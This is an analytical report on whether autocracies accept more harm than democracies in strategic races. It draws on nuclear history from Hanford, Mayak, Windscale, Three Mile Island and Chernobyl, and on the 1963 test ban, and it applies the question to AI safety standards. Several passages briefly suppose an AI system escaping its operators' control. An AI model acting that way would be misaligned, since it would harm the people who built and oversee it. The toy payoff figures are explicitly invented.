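# Regime type and willingness to accept externalities in the race for AI capability

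## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Regime type is the kind of government a state has, above all whether it is a democracy or an autocracy. In a democracy, rulers can lose office in free elections, and courts, a legislature and the press hold them in check. In an autocracy, free elections cannot remove the rulers. Governments of both kinds have let mines, factories and weapons plants injure workers or pollute the surrounding land so that an industry could grow quickly. Political scientists have argued for decades over which kind does this more readily, usually about pollution. The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence (AI), because thorough testing takes time and many American politicians fear that China will use that time to get ahead.

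Applied to AI, the argument is that autocracies will cut corners on safety, so strict safety standards would put democracies at too great a disadvantage. A safety standard here means any rule or practice that limits harm but takes extra time or money. Politicians tend to state only the conclusion. Announcing a hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to outrace it and not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". House Speaker Mike Johnson argued in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes Cruz, calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that officials and AI firms strategically use the language of national security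 to achieve it.

The argument rests on three statements:

- Autocracies have accepted more harm than democracies for the sake of industries they cared about.
- This historical difference carries over to AI.
- Restraint is futile when a rival shows none, because the restrained state loses its lead and gets nothing for it.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. Even if the record on coal smoke is clear, it might be a poor guide to AI, since some AI risks, such as loss of control (an AI system acting against its operators' wishes in a way they cannot stop), could harm the rulers as well as the public. The claim that restraint is futile is about strategy, and it would need the same support if the rival were another democracy.

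Regime type is also part of what people think is at stake in the race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), says the most common motive for such a race is the fear that a Chinese win would mean the victory of autocracy over liberal democracy. Someone could hold that fear while believing that Chinese safety standards are strict. The fear is a reason to value the lead more, but it is not evidence about who will cut corners on safety.

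### Externalities, strategic industries and races to the bottom

An externality is a harm that an activity causes to people who neither chose it nor are paid for it. The standard example is smoke drifting from a smelter over a village. Harm to workers fits the definition only in some cases, such as when an employer hides dust readings from miners, who then cannot agree to the risk. A miner who knows the danger and earns extra for it has accepted a bargain, though perhaps a bad one.

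A strategic industry is one that a government treats as vital to its power or security and is therefore willing to spend or risk more on. Because the definition depends on the government's attitude, the same industry can be strategic in one country and ordinary in another.

In a race to the bottom, states lower their standards in turn because each fears losing ground to the others. Lax rules in two states are not enough to show such a race, since each state may have its own reasons for them. The evidence has to show one state loosening its rules in response to another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes control this dynamic but struggles to do so outside the bounds of a sovereign state. A country can bind all its domestic competitors with one law, but competing countries need an agreement with verification, meaning some way for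 each party to check that the others comply.

### Measuring regime type

Researchers who compare many countries over long periods need a numerical measure of regime type. Two projects, V-Dem and Polity, publish series that go back far enough to cover the whole nuclear age.

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), based at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1. The electoral half measures whether elections are free, fair and recurring, with universal suffrage and freedom for parties and media. The liberal half covers whether the legislature and courts constrain the executive and whether the law protects civil liberties. For 2025, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) gives France 0.80, the United Kingdom 0.69, the United States 0.57, India 0.26 and China 0.04. It also sorts countries into liberal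 democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. The United States has just dropped out of the top category, and India counts as an autocracy although it holds multi-party elections.

Polity scores run from −10 to +10, and a country counts as a democracy at +6 or higher. Coders assess how the executive comes to power, what limits it and how open political competition is, then subtract points for autocracy from points for democracy. The Center for Systemic Peace, the American group that runs the project, stresses that Polity records political practice, even where it differs from the constitution. The published series covers 1800 to 2018. Regular updates stopped when American government funding ended in February 2020, although the group has since announced a score of 0 for the United States as of January 2025.

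Measures of democracy can diverge widely. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* compares several. Between 2024 and 2025 the United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on V-Dem's index, from 84 to 81 on Freedom House's 100-point scale of political rights and civil liberties, and from 7.85 to 7.65 on the Economist Intelligence Unit's ten-point scale. The result of a statistical study that includes recent American data could therefore depend on which index it uses.

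The categories need even more care than the scores. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies in 2025 but accept that, given measurement error, the number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. In a commentary printed with the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-off points arbitrary and warn that countries in different categories may be quite similar. A scale is therefore better wherever the data allow one.

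A single score also combines components that may have opposite effects. Escher and Walter-Rogg (2018), in *Does the Conceptualization and Measurement of Democracy Quality Matter*, warn that the effects of elections, civil rights, political rights and checks on the executive could cancel out in a summary index, so that a researcher finds no effect of democracy. The components can also change separately, as in 2025, when the American score fell because congressional control weakened, the press became less free and the courts less independent. V-Dem's measures of elections did not change, partly because its experts reassess them only in election years.

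Both projects rate whole countries, so neither index measures how democratic a particular strategic industry is. A state can score near the top of either scale and still build a weapon at a closed site where no reporter may enter and no court hears complaints.

### Why democracies might accept less harm

If a factory poisons a river, voters downstream can turn against the government that allowed it, provided they know what happened and whom to blame. Free media help them find out, and independent courts let them demand that officials enforce existing rules. Escher and Walter-Rogg collect these mechanisms from earlier work and add that the median-income voter bears less of the cost of strict environmental rules than a political and economic elite with a larger share of national income. An elected government answers to that voter, while an autocrat answers more to the elite.

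Selectorate theory makes this more exact. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) describe every political system by two numbers. S is the size of the selectorate, the people with an institutional say in choosing the leader. W is the size of the winning coalition, the smallest group of them whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and electoral rules require a large winning coalition. In an autocracy, the winning coalition is often a small group of powerful people, and the selectorate is those whose military rank or party membership lets them aspire to join it.

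A leader keeps the coalition loyal with private goods, such as monopolies and kickbacks, which go only to supporters, and with public goods, which benefit everyone. In an example from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a leader with $1,000 can spend it all on a public good worth $20 to each person in society or divide it among the coalition. Members of a coalition of 10 prefer the cash, which comes to $100 each, but members of a coalition of 100 would get only $10 each and prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same at 50 members. Clean air and safe reactors are public goods in this sense, so a ruler with a small coalition has little reason to supply them, especially if the coalition's members own the plant.

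The theory also predicts that supporters are more loyal when W/S is small. A supporter who defects to a challenger may not get a place in the challenger's coalition, and in the model the chance of getting one is W/S. If a leader needs ten backers from a selectorate of 1,000, that chance is one in a hundred. Defection is then so risky that the leader can spend less on everyone and still stay in power.

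This argument relies on the strong simplifying assumptions that all members of the selectorate have the same tastes and the same weight. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also count national security as a public good, so a leader with a large coalition has a strong incentive to protect people from a rival state as well as from pollution. The theory by itself does not settle which takes priority when the two conflict.

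Autocrats also face pressure from below. Xiang and Lo (2024), in *Authoritarian environmentalism 2.0*, cite a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences report which found that pollution contributed to half of the protests in China that drew more than 10,000 people between 2000 and 2013. A ruler who fears protests gives some weight to harm even without fearing elections, but how much is an empirical question.

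### Why democracies might accept as much, or more

Elections help stop a harm only when voters want it stopped. von Stein (2020), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and Everything in Between*, tested this across countries and found strong support for the view that the link between elections and environmental policy depends on what citizens want. The effect of civil liberties likewise depends on which groups in society hold power, since a free press and free association help industry lobbies as well as environmental campaigns. When the harm falls on one valley but the whole country benefits from the jobs or the weapons, the valley's residents can be outvoted.

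Timing also makes strict rules harder for democracies to adopt, because the burdens arrive before the next election, while the benefits may arrive decades later or go to people who cannot vote yet. Escher and Walter-Rogg add that governments with many veto players, whose consent a new law needs, find it harder to act at all. Von Stein expected such constraints to slow policy change in either direction, which would also protect a good standard from repeal, but found only limited evidence that they slow it.

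Some writers conclude that autocracies could protect the environment better than democracies. Beeson (2010), writing about East and Southeast Asia, suggested that autocracies "may even prove more capable" of dealing with the region's environmental pressures than some of its democracies, a prospect he found dispiriting. Gilley (2012), in *Authoritarian Environmentalism and China's Response to Climate Change*, gave the idea its working definition, a non-participatory approach to making and carrying out policy in the face of severe environmental challenges. The approach is attractive because a government that doesn't have to consult can act quickly, for example by ordering a factory to shut within a month.

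Gilley's study of Chinese climate policy, however, found this approach better at issuing plans and targets than at delivering results. *Coming to Terms with the Authoritarian Alternative* (Beeson, 2017) describes China as both one of the world's largest polluters and its largest investor in renewable energy, so both sides can cite China as evidence. The lesson for AI is that an autocracy could impose a strict safety standard very quickly and lift it just as quickly, and that an announced standard is weak evidence of what happens in the laboratory.

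Secrecy is probably the most serious objection to the democratic case, because it disables several mechanisms of democratic restraint at once. Voters cannot punish a harm they have never heard of, and courts cannot weigh evidence that the state has classified. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence built in a race would necessarily come quickly, in secret and without public input, even in a country that raced in the name of democracy. If so, democratic restraint would be weakest in the industries where governments most want to move fast.

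### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these arguments fit together. Let G be the gain from relaxing a safety standard, which is gaining or keeping a lead over a rival. Let H be the expected harm to the state's own people, and let w be the weight its rulers give that harm, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The state relaxes the standard when G is greater than wH. Suppose w is 0.8 in the democracy and 0.3 in the autocracy. These figures are illustrative and not based on data.

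In an ordinary industry, suppose the lead is worth G = 6 and the harm is H = 10. The democracy counts the harm as 8 and keeps the standard, while the autocracy counts it as 3 and relaxes the standard. This is the historical difference in its pure form, and with H = 10 it appears only when G is between 3 and 8. The democracy has no reason to follow its rival here, because the lead it loses is worth 6 and it counts the harm from following as 8.

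In a strategic industry G is larger, say 12, and H stays at 10. Now both relax. The table shows the result of each combination, with the democracy's figure first, assuming that losing the lead hurts as much as winning it helps.

| | Autocracy keeps its standard | Autocracy relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Democracy keeps its standard** | 0, 0 | −12, 9 |
| **Democracy relaxes** | 4, −12 | −8, −3 |

Each state does better by relaxing, whatever its rival does. But when both relax, neither gains a lead, and the democracy ends up with −8 and the autocracy with −3, whereas mutual restraint would have given each of them 0. The democracy would relax even against a perfectly careful rival, because it would get 4 instead of 0. Even a government that counted every harm in full would relax, because the prize of 12 exceeds the harm of 10. The result therefore comes from the size of the prize, not from the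 autocracy's low regard for harm.

Regime type still matters to an agreement. Compared with both relaxing, mutual restraint is worth 8 to the democracy and 3 to the autocracy. The democracy would gain 4 by cheating on the agreement, and the autocracy would gain 9. The autocracy has less to lose if the deal collapses and more to gain by breaking it secretly, so a democracy has good reason to insist on verification.

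The weights are assumptions, and they could depend on something other than regime type. *Autocratic angels?* found that economic development was the best predictor of how countries perform on environmental targets, so a rich autocracy might have a higher w than a poor democracy. Secrecy can also lower w. If it cut the democracy's weight from 0.8 to 0.5, the democracy would count the harm in the ordinary industry as 5 and would relax there too.

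An AI system that escapes control might also harm the people who ordered it built, so suppose H = 20 and w = 0.8 for both states, with G still at 12. Each state then counts the harm as 16 and keeps its standard without any agreement. Both changes are necessary, because the autocracy counts the harm as only 6 and relaxes its standard if its weight is still 0.3, and both states relax if H is still 10. The formal models of AI races that economists and others have built since 2016 treat risk and rivalry in much more detail, but this version already captures much of the disagreement over AI. People disagree about how bad the harm would be, whether rulers in either system believe it would reach them, and how much those rulers think the lead is worth. If G were above 16, both states would relax their standards again. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns of officials in that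 position, who are willing to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because lagging behind a rival seems unacceptable to them.

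## 1943–1986: Nuclear plants and accidents in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union

In the 1940s the United States and the Soviet Union each built a plant to make plutonium, the metal at the core of most nuclear weapons. Both plants used much the same technology and operated in secret for governments that urgently wanted bombs, so comparing them is unusually close to a controlled comparison of a democracy and an autocracy in one strategic industry. Britain, a democracy with much less money, built its own plutonium reactors at Windscale in north-west England. Accidents at Windscale, at the Soviet plant and later at two civilian power stations extend the comparison to other conditions.

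A curie is a unit of radioactivity equal to 37 billion atomic decays a second, and a petabecquerel (PBq) is about 27,000 curies. A gray (Gy) measures the energy that radiation leaves in the body, and a sievert (Sv) adjusts this for how harmful the type of radiation is. For gamma rays, which gave workers most of their external dose, one gray equals one sievert.

### Hanford and Mayak

Hanford, in Washington State, began making plutonium in September 1944, and Mayak, in the southern Urals, started its first reactor in June 1948. Reactors at both sites turned some of their uranium fuel into plutonium, and chemical plants then dissolved the fuel to extract the plutonium. Dissolving the fuel released radioactive gases, mainly iodine-131, and left large amounts of liquid waste. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so operators could avoid most of the iodine emissions by letting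 the fuel cool for a few months first. In Hanford's early years they often waited only days because plutonium was urgently needed, according to the National Research Council's *Summary and Conclusions*, a review of the official study of Hanford's releases.

The historian Kate Brown compared the two sites in *Plutopia* (2013). Physics World's *Plutonium's toxic legacy* reports Brown's estimate that each plant released at least 200 million curies over four decades, twice as much as the Chernobyl accident. Brown later raised the figure to 350 million each in an interview with the Carnegie Council. The total covers waste that operators put into rivers, up smokestacks and into trenches and holes in the ground. Brown stresses that most of the releases happened during normal operation rather than in accidents.

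A total in curies is a poor guide to harm, however, because it adds up substances that differ greatly in danger. Hanford's reactors drew cooling water from the Columbia River and returned it radioactive, releasing 13,300 curies a day by 1959 according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. That is almost five million curies a year, but much of it was short-lived (sodium-24, for example, halves every 15 hours). The HEDRP Technical Steering Panel's *Source Term Subcommittee*, part of the official dose reconstruction, concluded that even in the mid-1960s, when river releases peaked, the river added far less to people's doses than the iodine released in 1944–1947 had. That iodine came to 685,000 curies, about a third of one percent of Brown's lower total, but the National Research Council noted that iodine-131 accounted for over 90% of the dose attributed to Hanford.

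Brown's comparison with Chernobyl is also shaky because it relies on an estimate of 50 to 100 million curies for that accident. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, later estimated about 380 million, roughly half of it inert gases. The figure of 200 million curies is better evidence of how both plants handled waste than of how much they harmed people.

People living near Mayak fared much worse than those near Hanford. The plant released liquid waste into the Techa, a small river, from 1949 to 1956, nearly all of it in the two years from December 1949. Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009), in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, put the discharge at over 100 PBq, or 2.7 million curies, and the number of riverside residents at 28,000. Officials began to forbid use of the water in 1951 and moved about 7,500 people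 away between 1953 and 1960, by which time these villagers had received most of their dose. Their average dose ranged from 35 to 1,700 mSv, depending on the village.

Around Hanford, the main danger was milk from cows that grazed on contaminated pasture, and children under five in three nearby counties received the highest doses. A federally funded study of 3,440 people who had lived near the plant as children estimated a mean dose of about 0.17 Gy to the thyroid, where iodine collects. Averaged over the whole body by the usual method, that is under 10 mSv, though the comparison is rough. The study found no link between dose and thyroid disease. The National Research Council criticised the early dose reconstruction work for leaving out migrant farm workers and covering Native American reservations incompletely.

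Neither the Soviet nor the American government told people that it was exposing them to radiation. Brown says that Soviet doctors examined the Techa villagers year after year while the authorities hid the reason from the villagers. American officials were almost as secretive. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in 1994, found that in 1946 security agents took a Hanford biologist round local farms under a false name. The biologist posed as an agriculture official and held a radiation probe to the animals' thyroids while the farmers were looking elsewhere. In 1954 Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, warned that parts of the Columbia might have to be closed to fishing. The plant issued no public warning for many years, partly because figures on contaminated fish might have revealed its plutonium output and partly to protect public relations.

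Permanent workers and their families had little reason to complain, because they lived in closed or company towns, Richland in Washington and Ozersk in the Urals, with better housing, schools and shops than their neighbours had. Although the United States was a democracy, Richland had neither elections nor private property in its early years, Brown told the Carnegie Council, since the federal government owned the town and a contractor ran it. The dirtiest jobs went to soldiers and prisoners in the Soviet Union and to migrant minority workers and soldiers in the United States. Neither plant monitored the temporary workers, according to *Plutopia*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk by Brown.

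The doses of permanent workers differ most. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* (Azizova, Grigoryeva and Hamada, 2026) reports a mean gamma dose of 0.43 Gy among 22,377 workers at Mayak's main plants. This is about 17 times the Hanford mean of 25.7 mSv, or about 0.026 Gy, which *Cancer Mortality through 2005 among a Pooled Cohort of U.S. Nuclear Workers* (Schubauer-Berigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2015) reports for 34,278 workers. In 1951 alone, the average Mayak worker received 0.25 Gy, nearly ten times the average Hanford worker's entire recorded dose. According to *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* (Zhang, Preston and colleagues, 2017), the Mayak average also exceeds that of the Japanese atomic bomb survivors in the main long-term study.

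Part of this gap exists because the studies cover different groups of workers. The Mayak study covers only the main plants, where people stayed 18 years on average. The Hanford study covers everyone the site monitored, including many professional staff, and half of them worked there for about six years or less. If dose rose in proportion to years worked, longer careers could explain a factor of three at most, which would still leave Mayak's doses more than five times higher. Missing Hanford records matter much less. *Ionizing Radiation and Mortality Among Hanford Workers* (2002) found gaps in 8% of annual records but estimated the total missing dose at 19 Sv, which is under 1 mSv per worker. Neither mean includes doses from inhaled plutonium, and Zhang and colleagues report that Mayak's workers inhaled far more of it than American or British workers.

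Both plants became much safer within a few years, long before the public could demand it. When the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over Hanford in 1947, its advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". By 1949 the plant's daily iodine emissions were a thousandth of their wartime peak. At Mayak, the mean annual dose fell from 0.25 Gy in 1951 to 0.05 Gy a decade later and eventually to 0.008 Gy. Neither country's regime type changed during this time, so it cannot explain either improvement. The likelier causes are the end of the rush for the first bombs and both sides' greater knowledge of the hazards.

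Even so, Hanford's managers deliberately reversed their precautions once. On 3 December 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test, they dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, instead of the usual 90 to 100, and left the iodine filters off. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants by their gases. ACHRE put this release, the "Green Run", at about 8,000 curies of iodine, while the official dose reconstruction's estimate was 9,000 to 11,000. The weather was unfavourable, and readings on nearby vegetation reached 400 times the level then thought to endanger livestock. Parker judged the risk to personnel negligible but reported that the plant's safety staff would resist a repeat.

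The Green Run released only about 1% as much iodine as Hanford did in 1945–1947. It matters as evidence because a democracy at peace knowingly released radioactive gas over its own citizens to learn about a rival.

The public learned of the Green Run in 1986. That February, according to ACHRE, the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages in response to activists' requests, and reporters and residents found it mentioned in them. Congress asked its auditors to look for similar cases, and the count of secret releases at American sites eventually reached several hundred. Thousands of people who had lived downwind sued the companies that had run Hanford, and the litigation lasted until 2015. Some information about Hanford's releases had been public before 1986. The site's environmental report for 1963, which the Atomic Energy Commission sold to the public, identified contaminated river fish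 as the main source of exposure but described the releases as within accepted limits.

### Kyshtym and Windscale

On 29 September 1957 a tank of highly radioactive waste at Mayak exploded after its cooling system failed. The accident is named after Kyshtym, the nearest town on ordinary maps. Standring and colleagues put the release at 740 PBq, of which about 90% fell close to the site. The other 74 PBq drifted north-east and left a trace some 300 km long across an area where 270,000 people lived. The authorities evacuated about 10,200 of them, those in the nearest villages within days and some others only after nearly two years. In the three closest villages, average doses to the bone marrow reached 570 mSv.

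Eleven days after the explosion, staff at Windscale found uranium fuel burning inside one of the two reactors that made plutonium for British bombs. They put the fire out with water after other methods had failed. A 2007 reassessment estimated that 1.8 PBq (about 49,000 curies) of iodine-131 escaped. Britain's worst nuclear accident released about 7% as much iodine as Hanford had in its first years of routine work. Filters on the chimneys caught some of the other radioactive material. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them despite complaints about the cost.

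The British government evacuated nobody, but within two days it began to ban the sale of milk from nearby farms, and it soon extended the ban to about 500 square kilometres for several weeks. The ban could not be kept secret, and newspapers reported the fire soon after it happened. Within weeks, William Penney, who had led the British bomb project, completed an official inquiry report that criticised the reactor's instruments and the way the authorities ran the site. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published only a summary because he feared the full text would turn the US Congress against sharing nuclear secrets with Britain. The full report came out in 1988, when the usual thirty-year secrecy period ended.

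The Soviet government published nothing about Kyshtym. Zhores Medvedev, a biologist in exile in London, described the disaster in 1976, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed his account as rubbish. The Central Intelligence Agency had known of a serious accident there since about 1960 but did not disclose it until an American campaign group obtained its files in 1977 under the Freedom of Information Act. Soviet officials confirmed the explosion only in 1989.

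Both accidents happened in programmes that were trying to catch up. British managers trimmed the metal casing of the fuel to get more plutonium out of it, and loaded the reactor with material for a hydrogen bomb that Macmillan wanted to test before an international ban on testing. The British state still responded faster and more openly than the Soviet one. In 1959 Parliament created an independent inspectorate for civilian reactors, but the law exempted the Atomic Energy Authority's own sites, including Windscale, where the fire had happened.

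### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Civilian power stations offer a test with less military secrecy. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The concrete containment building around the reactor held in almost all the radioactive material apart from inert gases. The two million people living nearest received an average dose of about 0.01 mSv, less than the dose from a chest X-ray.

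Chernobyl's reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, had no containment building. On 26 April 1986, during a test at low power, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button and the reactor exploded. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities evacuated some 116,000 people that year. By 2005 doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people who had been children or adolescents in the worst-hit areas. A large share of these were caused by contaminated milk, which the authorities had failed to withdraw quickly. After its 1957 reactor accident, Britain had withdrawn milk within two days.

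Some engineers knew about weaknesses in the reactors at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl before the accidents. In 1977, at an Ohio plant of the same make as Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and operators made the same mistake that Three Mile Island's operators later made, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in writing that a repeat at higher power could be serious, but the company did not pass the warning on to its customers. In Chernobyl's reactor type, inserting all the control rods could, under some conditions, briefly raise the power instead of lowering it. Soviet specialists had seen this in tests at a Lithuanian reactor in 1983, yet most plants had not received the fix and Chernobyl's operators did not know the danger. Both systems therefore failed to get warnings to the operators, although the American company had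 mislaid its warning while the Soviet industry treated the faults of its reactors as confidential.

The aftermath was very different. A local radio station reported the emergency at Three Mile Island within about an hour of its declaration. The operating company played down the danger, and that afternoon Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor publicly accused it of giving conflicting information. A presidential commission held hearings and, seven months after the accident, published its findings, including the 1977 warning. Regulators then ordered changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency plans, and the industry set up its own inspection body.

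The Soviet government evacuated Pripyat, the nearest city, about 36 hours after the Chernobyl explosion. It did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, more than two days after the explosion, when Swedish monitors had already detected the fallout. In August Soviet scientists gave a conference in Vienna an unusually full account, but they blamed the operators and said little about the control rods. A court convicted six staff members in 1987. Engineers modified the remaining reactors of the type, so officials had clearly understood the fault. The International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers revised their account of the causes only in 1992, after Soviet investigators had published theirs. Public anger had already become a political force, and in 1990 Ukraine's parliament, newly chosen in competitive elections, halted the building of new reactors.

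Brown argues that Western institutions also avoided asking how much harm Chernobyl had done. The Carnegie Council interview describes a World Health Organization team of three scientists who visited seven places in five days and found no health problems. Brown complains that nobody has carried out a long-term study of the health effects. This is too broad, since researchers have followed thousands of exposed children and clean-up workers for decades, but no comparable study exists for the general population.

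### Secrecy, poverty, a late start and rivalry

The table compares how long each government kept the public in the dark.

| Event | What the public heard at the time | Fuller disclosure | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford's iodine releases and the Green Run, 1944–1949 | Nothing | 1986 | Activists requested documents |
| Techa River releases, 1949–1956 | Bans on using the river, without the reason | About 1990 | Soviet political opening |
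| Kyshtym explosion, 1957 | Nothing | 1989 | Soviet political opening |
| Windscale fire, 1957 | News of the fire, a milk ban, an official summary | 1988 | Thirty-year limit on secrecy |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | News the same morning | Seven months later | Presidential commission |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | A short statement after two days | 1991–1992 for the design faults | Soviet political opening |

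Disclosure about the secret plutonium plants took nearly as long in the democratic United States (37 years) as in the autocratic Soviet Union (about 40). Americans could request documents, question officials in Congress and sue, and these checks worked under an ordinary administration. Soviet citizens had to wait until their government relaxed censorship, by which time the regime itself was changing. The American checks came decades too late to protect the children who drank the contaminated milk in 1945.

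Poverty probably explains part of why workers' doses were higher at Mayak, but very little of the state's silence about the danger. By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, Soviet income per head in 1950 was about 30% of the American level, and the country had just lost some 27 million people in the war. Brown says that Mayak dumped its most radioactive waste into the Techa after running out of storage tanks, a problem that money could have solved. But telling villagers not to drink the water would have cost very little, and the state could afford to supply Ozersk's shops to the same standard as the leadership in Moscow. The Soviet nuclear industry could also meet a higher safety standard when a customer insisted. It supplied Finland, a democracy, with two reactors that started up in 1977 and 1980 inside Western-style containments, while building reactors without them at home.

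Mayak also started nearly four years after Hanford, so it is unfair to compare them in the same calendar year. Each did its worst damage in its first three or four years and improved quickly afterwards, which suggests that how long a plant had been running mattered more than the date. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high early doses at Mayak to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. That can only be part of the explanation, because the Soviet authorities had adopted radiation safety rules in 1948 and, in Brown's account, Mayak's managers spoke of the work as a front line where some people would die. Starting later should also have let them learn more from other people's experience.

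Fear of falling behind is probably the best explanation for why both countries accepted so much harm. Brown describes how each plant helped the other get funding, since a breakthrough on one side justified more production on the other. Until 1949 only the United States had the bomb, so the Soviet Union had more to fear, and some of the extra harm at Mayak may reflect its position in the race rather than its regime. Britain was also behind, and poorer than the United States, and Windscale's managers took risks to catch up. Yet British plutonium workers inhaled much less plutonium on average than Mayak's. *Cancer mortality and morbidity among plutonium workers at the Sellafield plant* (Omar, Barber and Smith, 1999) found that cancer mortality among the 14,319 people who worked at the site between 1947 and 1975 was 5% below the national rate, though people fit enough to hold a job are usually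 healthier than average. Britain is only one case, but it suggests that being behind in the race does not by itself lead to doses like Mayak's.

Secrecy is harder to separate from regime type because regime type partly determines it. Secrecy also made a large difference within the United States, where the public learned of Three Mile Island within hours and of the Green Run after 37 years. Hanford's last plutonium reactor, which ran until 1987, also lacked the kind of containment that regulators required of commercial plants. Officials had reasons for secrecy besides keeping information from the Soviet Union. From 1949 to 1952 the Army scattered radioactive dust and pellets in the Utah desert to test weapons, and a briefing for President Truman advised against telling the public because of the "adverse public reaction" that might follow. Goodman, who studied the secret releases for ACHRE,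 writes that the AEC's insurance branch helped decide which documents to declassify, to protect the agency from lawsuits.

In the American and British cases, officials hid the harm because courts and voters might have held them to account. Secrecy in both countries covered the weapons programmes but left the power stations largely open to public scrutiny. The Soviet state also applied secrecy to the civilian reactors at Chernobyl, and did not tell the operators there about a fault in the shutdown system.

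## 1963–1990s: The first agreements between democracies and autocracies

Both governments accepted so much harm at Hanford and Mayak mainly because each feared the other would get ahead. If that is right, an agreement that held both back should have allowed both to be more careful. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 test this idea. In each, democracies and autocracies promised to stop doing something that harmed or endangered people. The test ban and the Montreal Protocol mostly worked, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons treaty for as long as it existed.

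### The Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The explosions scattered radioactive dust, or fallout, far beyond the test sites. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to the death of a crew member. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed health, although its own studies had raised concerns about radioactive strontium in food. In 2001 American government scientists tentatively estimated that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

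Officials could not hide these explosions as they had hidden Hanford's iodine, and protest spread around the world. In 1954 President Eisenhower complained to the National Security Council that "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." Soviet leaders did not face voters, yet they were the first to propose a test ban, in 1955. Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* describes both sides' proposals from those years as mainly propaganda. In 1958 the three powers agreed to pause testing, after each had hurried through a last round. The pause lasted nearly three years without any inspectors. The Soviet Union ended it on 1 September 1961, under pressure from its military, and the United States resumed testing underground that month.

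Verification was the main obstacle to a permanent ban on all tests. Debris from an atmospheric test drifts across borders, where aircraft can collect it. The United States learned of the first Soviet bomb this way in 1949. An underground test leaves little to detect except a tremor that resembles an earthquake. Experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The American government wanted to send inspectors when the cause of a tremor was in doubt. It first asked for 20 inspections a year and later considered eight to ten enough, and President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three in late 1962 and withdrew the offer the next summer.

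The gap was only a few visits a year, but any visit was a problem for a closed state. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The Soviets also had some reason for suspicion, since Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. An autocracy may therefore refuse verification even if it means to comply, because inspectors would learn other things it wants to hide, so its refusal is weaker evidence of planned cheating than it looks.

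In ten days of talks in July 1963, the two sides agreed on a ban that needed no inspectors. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests as long as the debris stayed inside the testing country. Kennedy (1963), in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, described the treaty as banning "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police". He also explained that a rival would gain little by cheating, because a test large enough to matter would probably be detected, the other side could then resume its own tests, and a state could legally improve its weapons by testing underground.

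The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, believed that American superiority depended on testing nuclear weapons in every environment, and their opposition would have defeated the test ban treaty in the Senate. Kennedy won their support by promising an aggressive underground testing programme and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Needing many people's consent thus made it harder for a democracy to accept a limit, as some critics of democratic environmental policy would predict.

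The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, and fallout declined. France, a democracy, continued until 1974, and China, an autocracy, until 1980. Both had started late and were trying to catch up, which suggests that rivalry mattered more than regime type. The treaty protected bystanders well but did little to slow the arms race, and underground testing continued for three more decades. Kimball and Boese add that much of the public pressure for a complete ban disappeared along with the visible harm.

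### The Biological Weapons Convention (1972)

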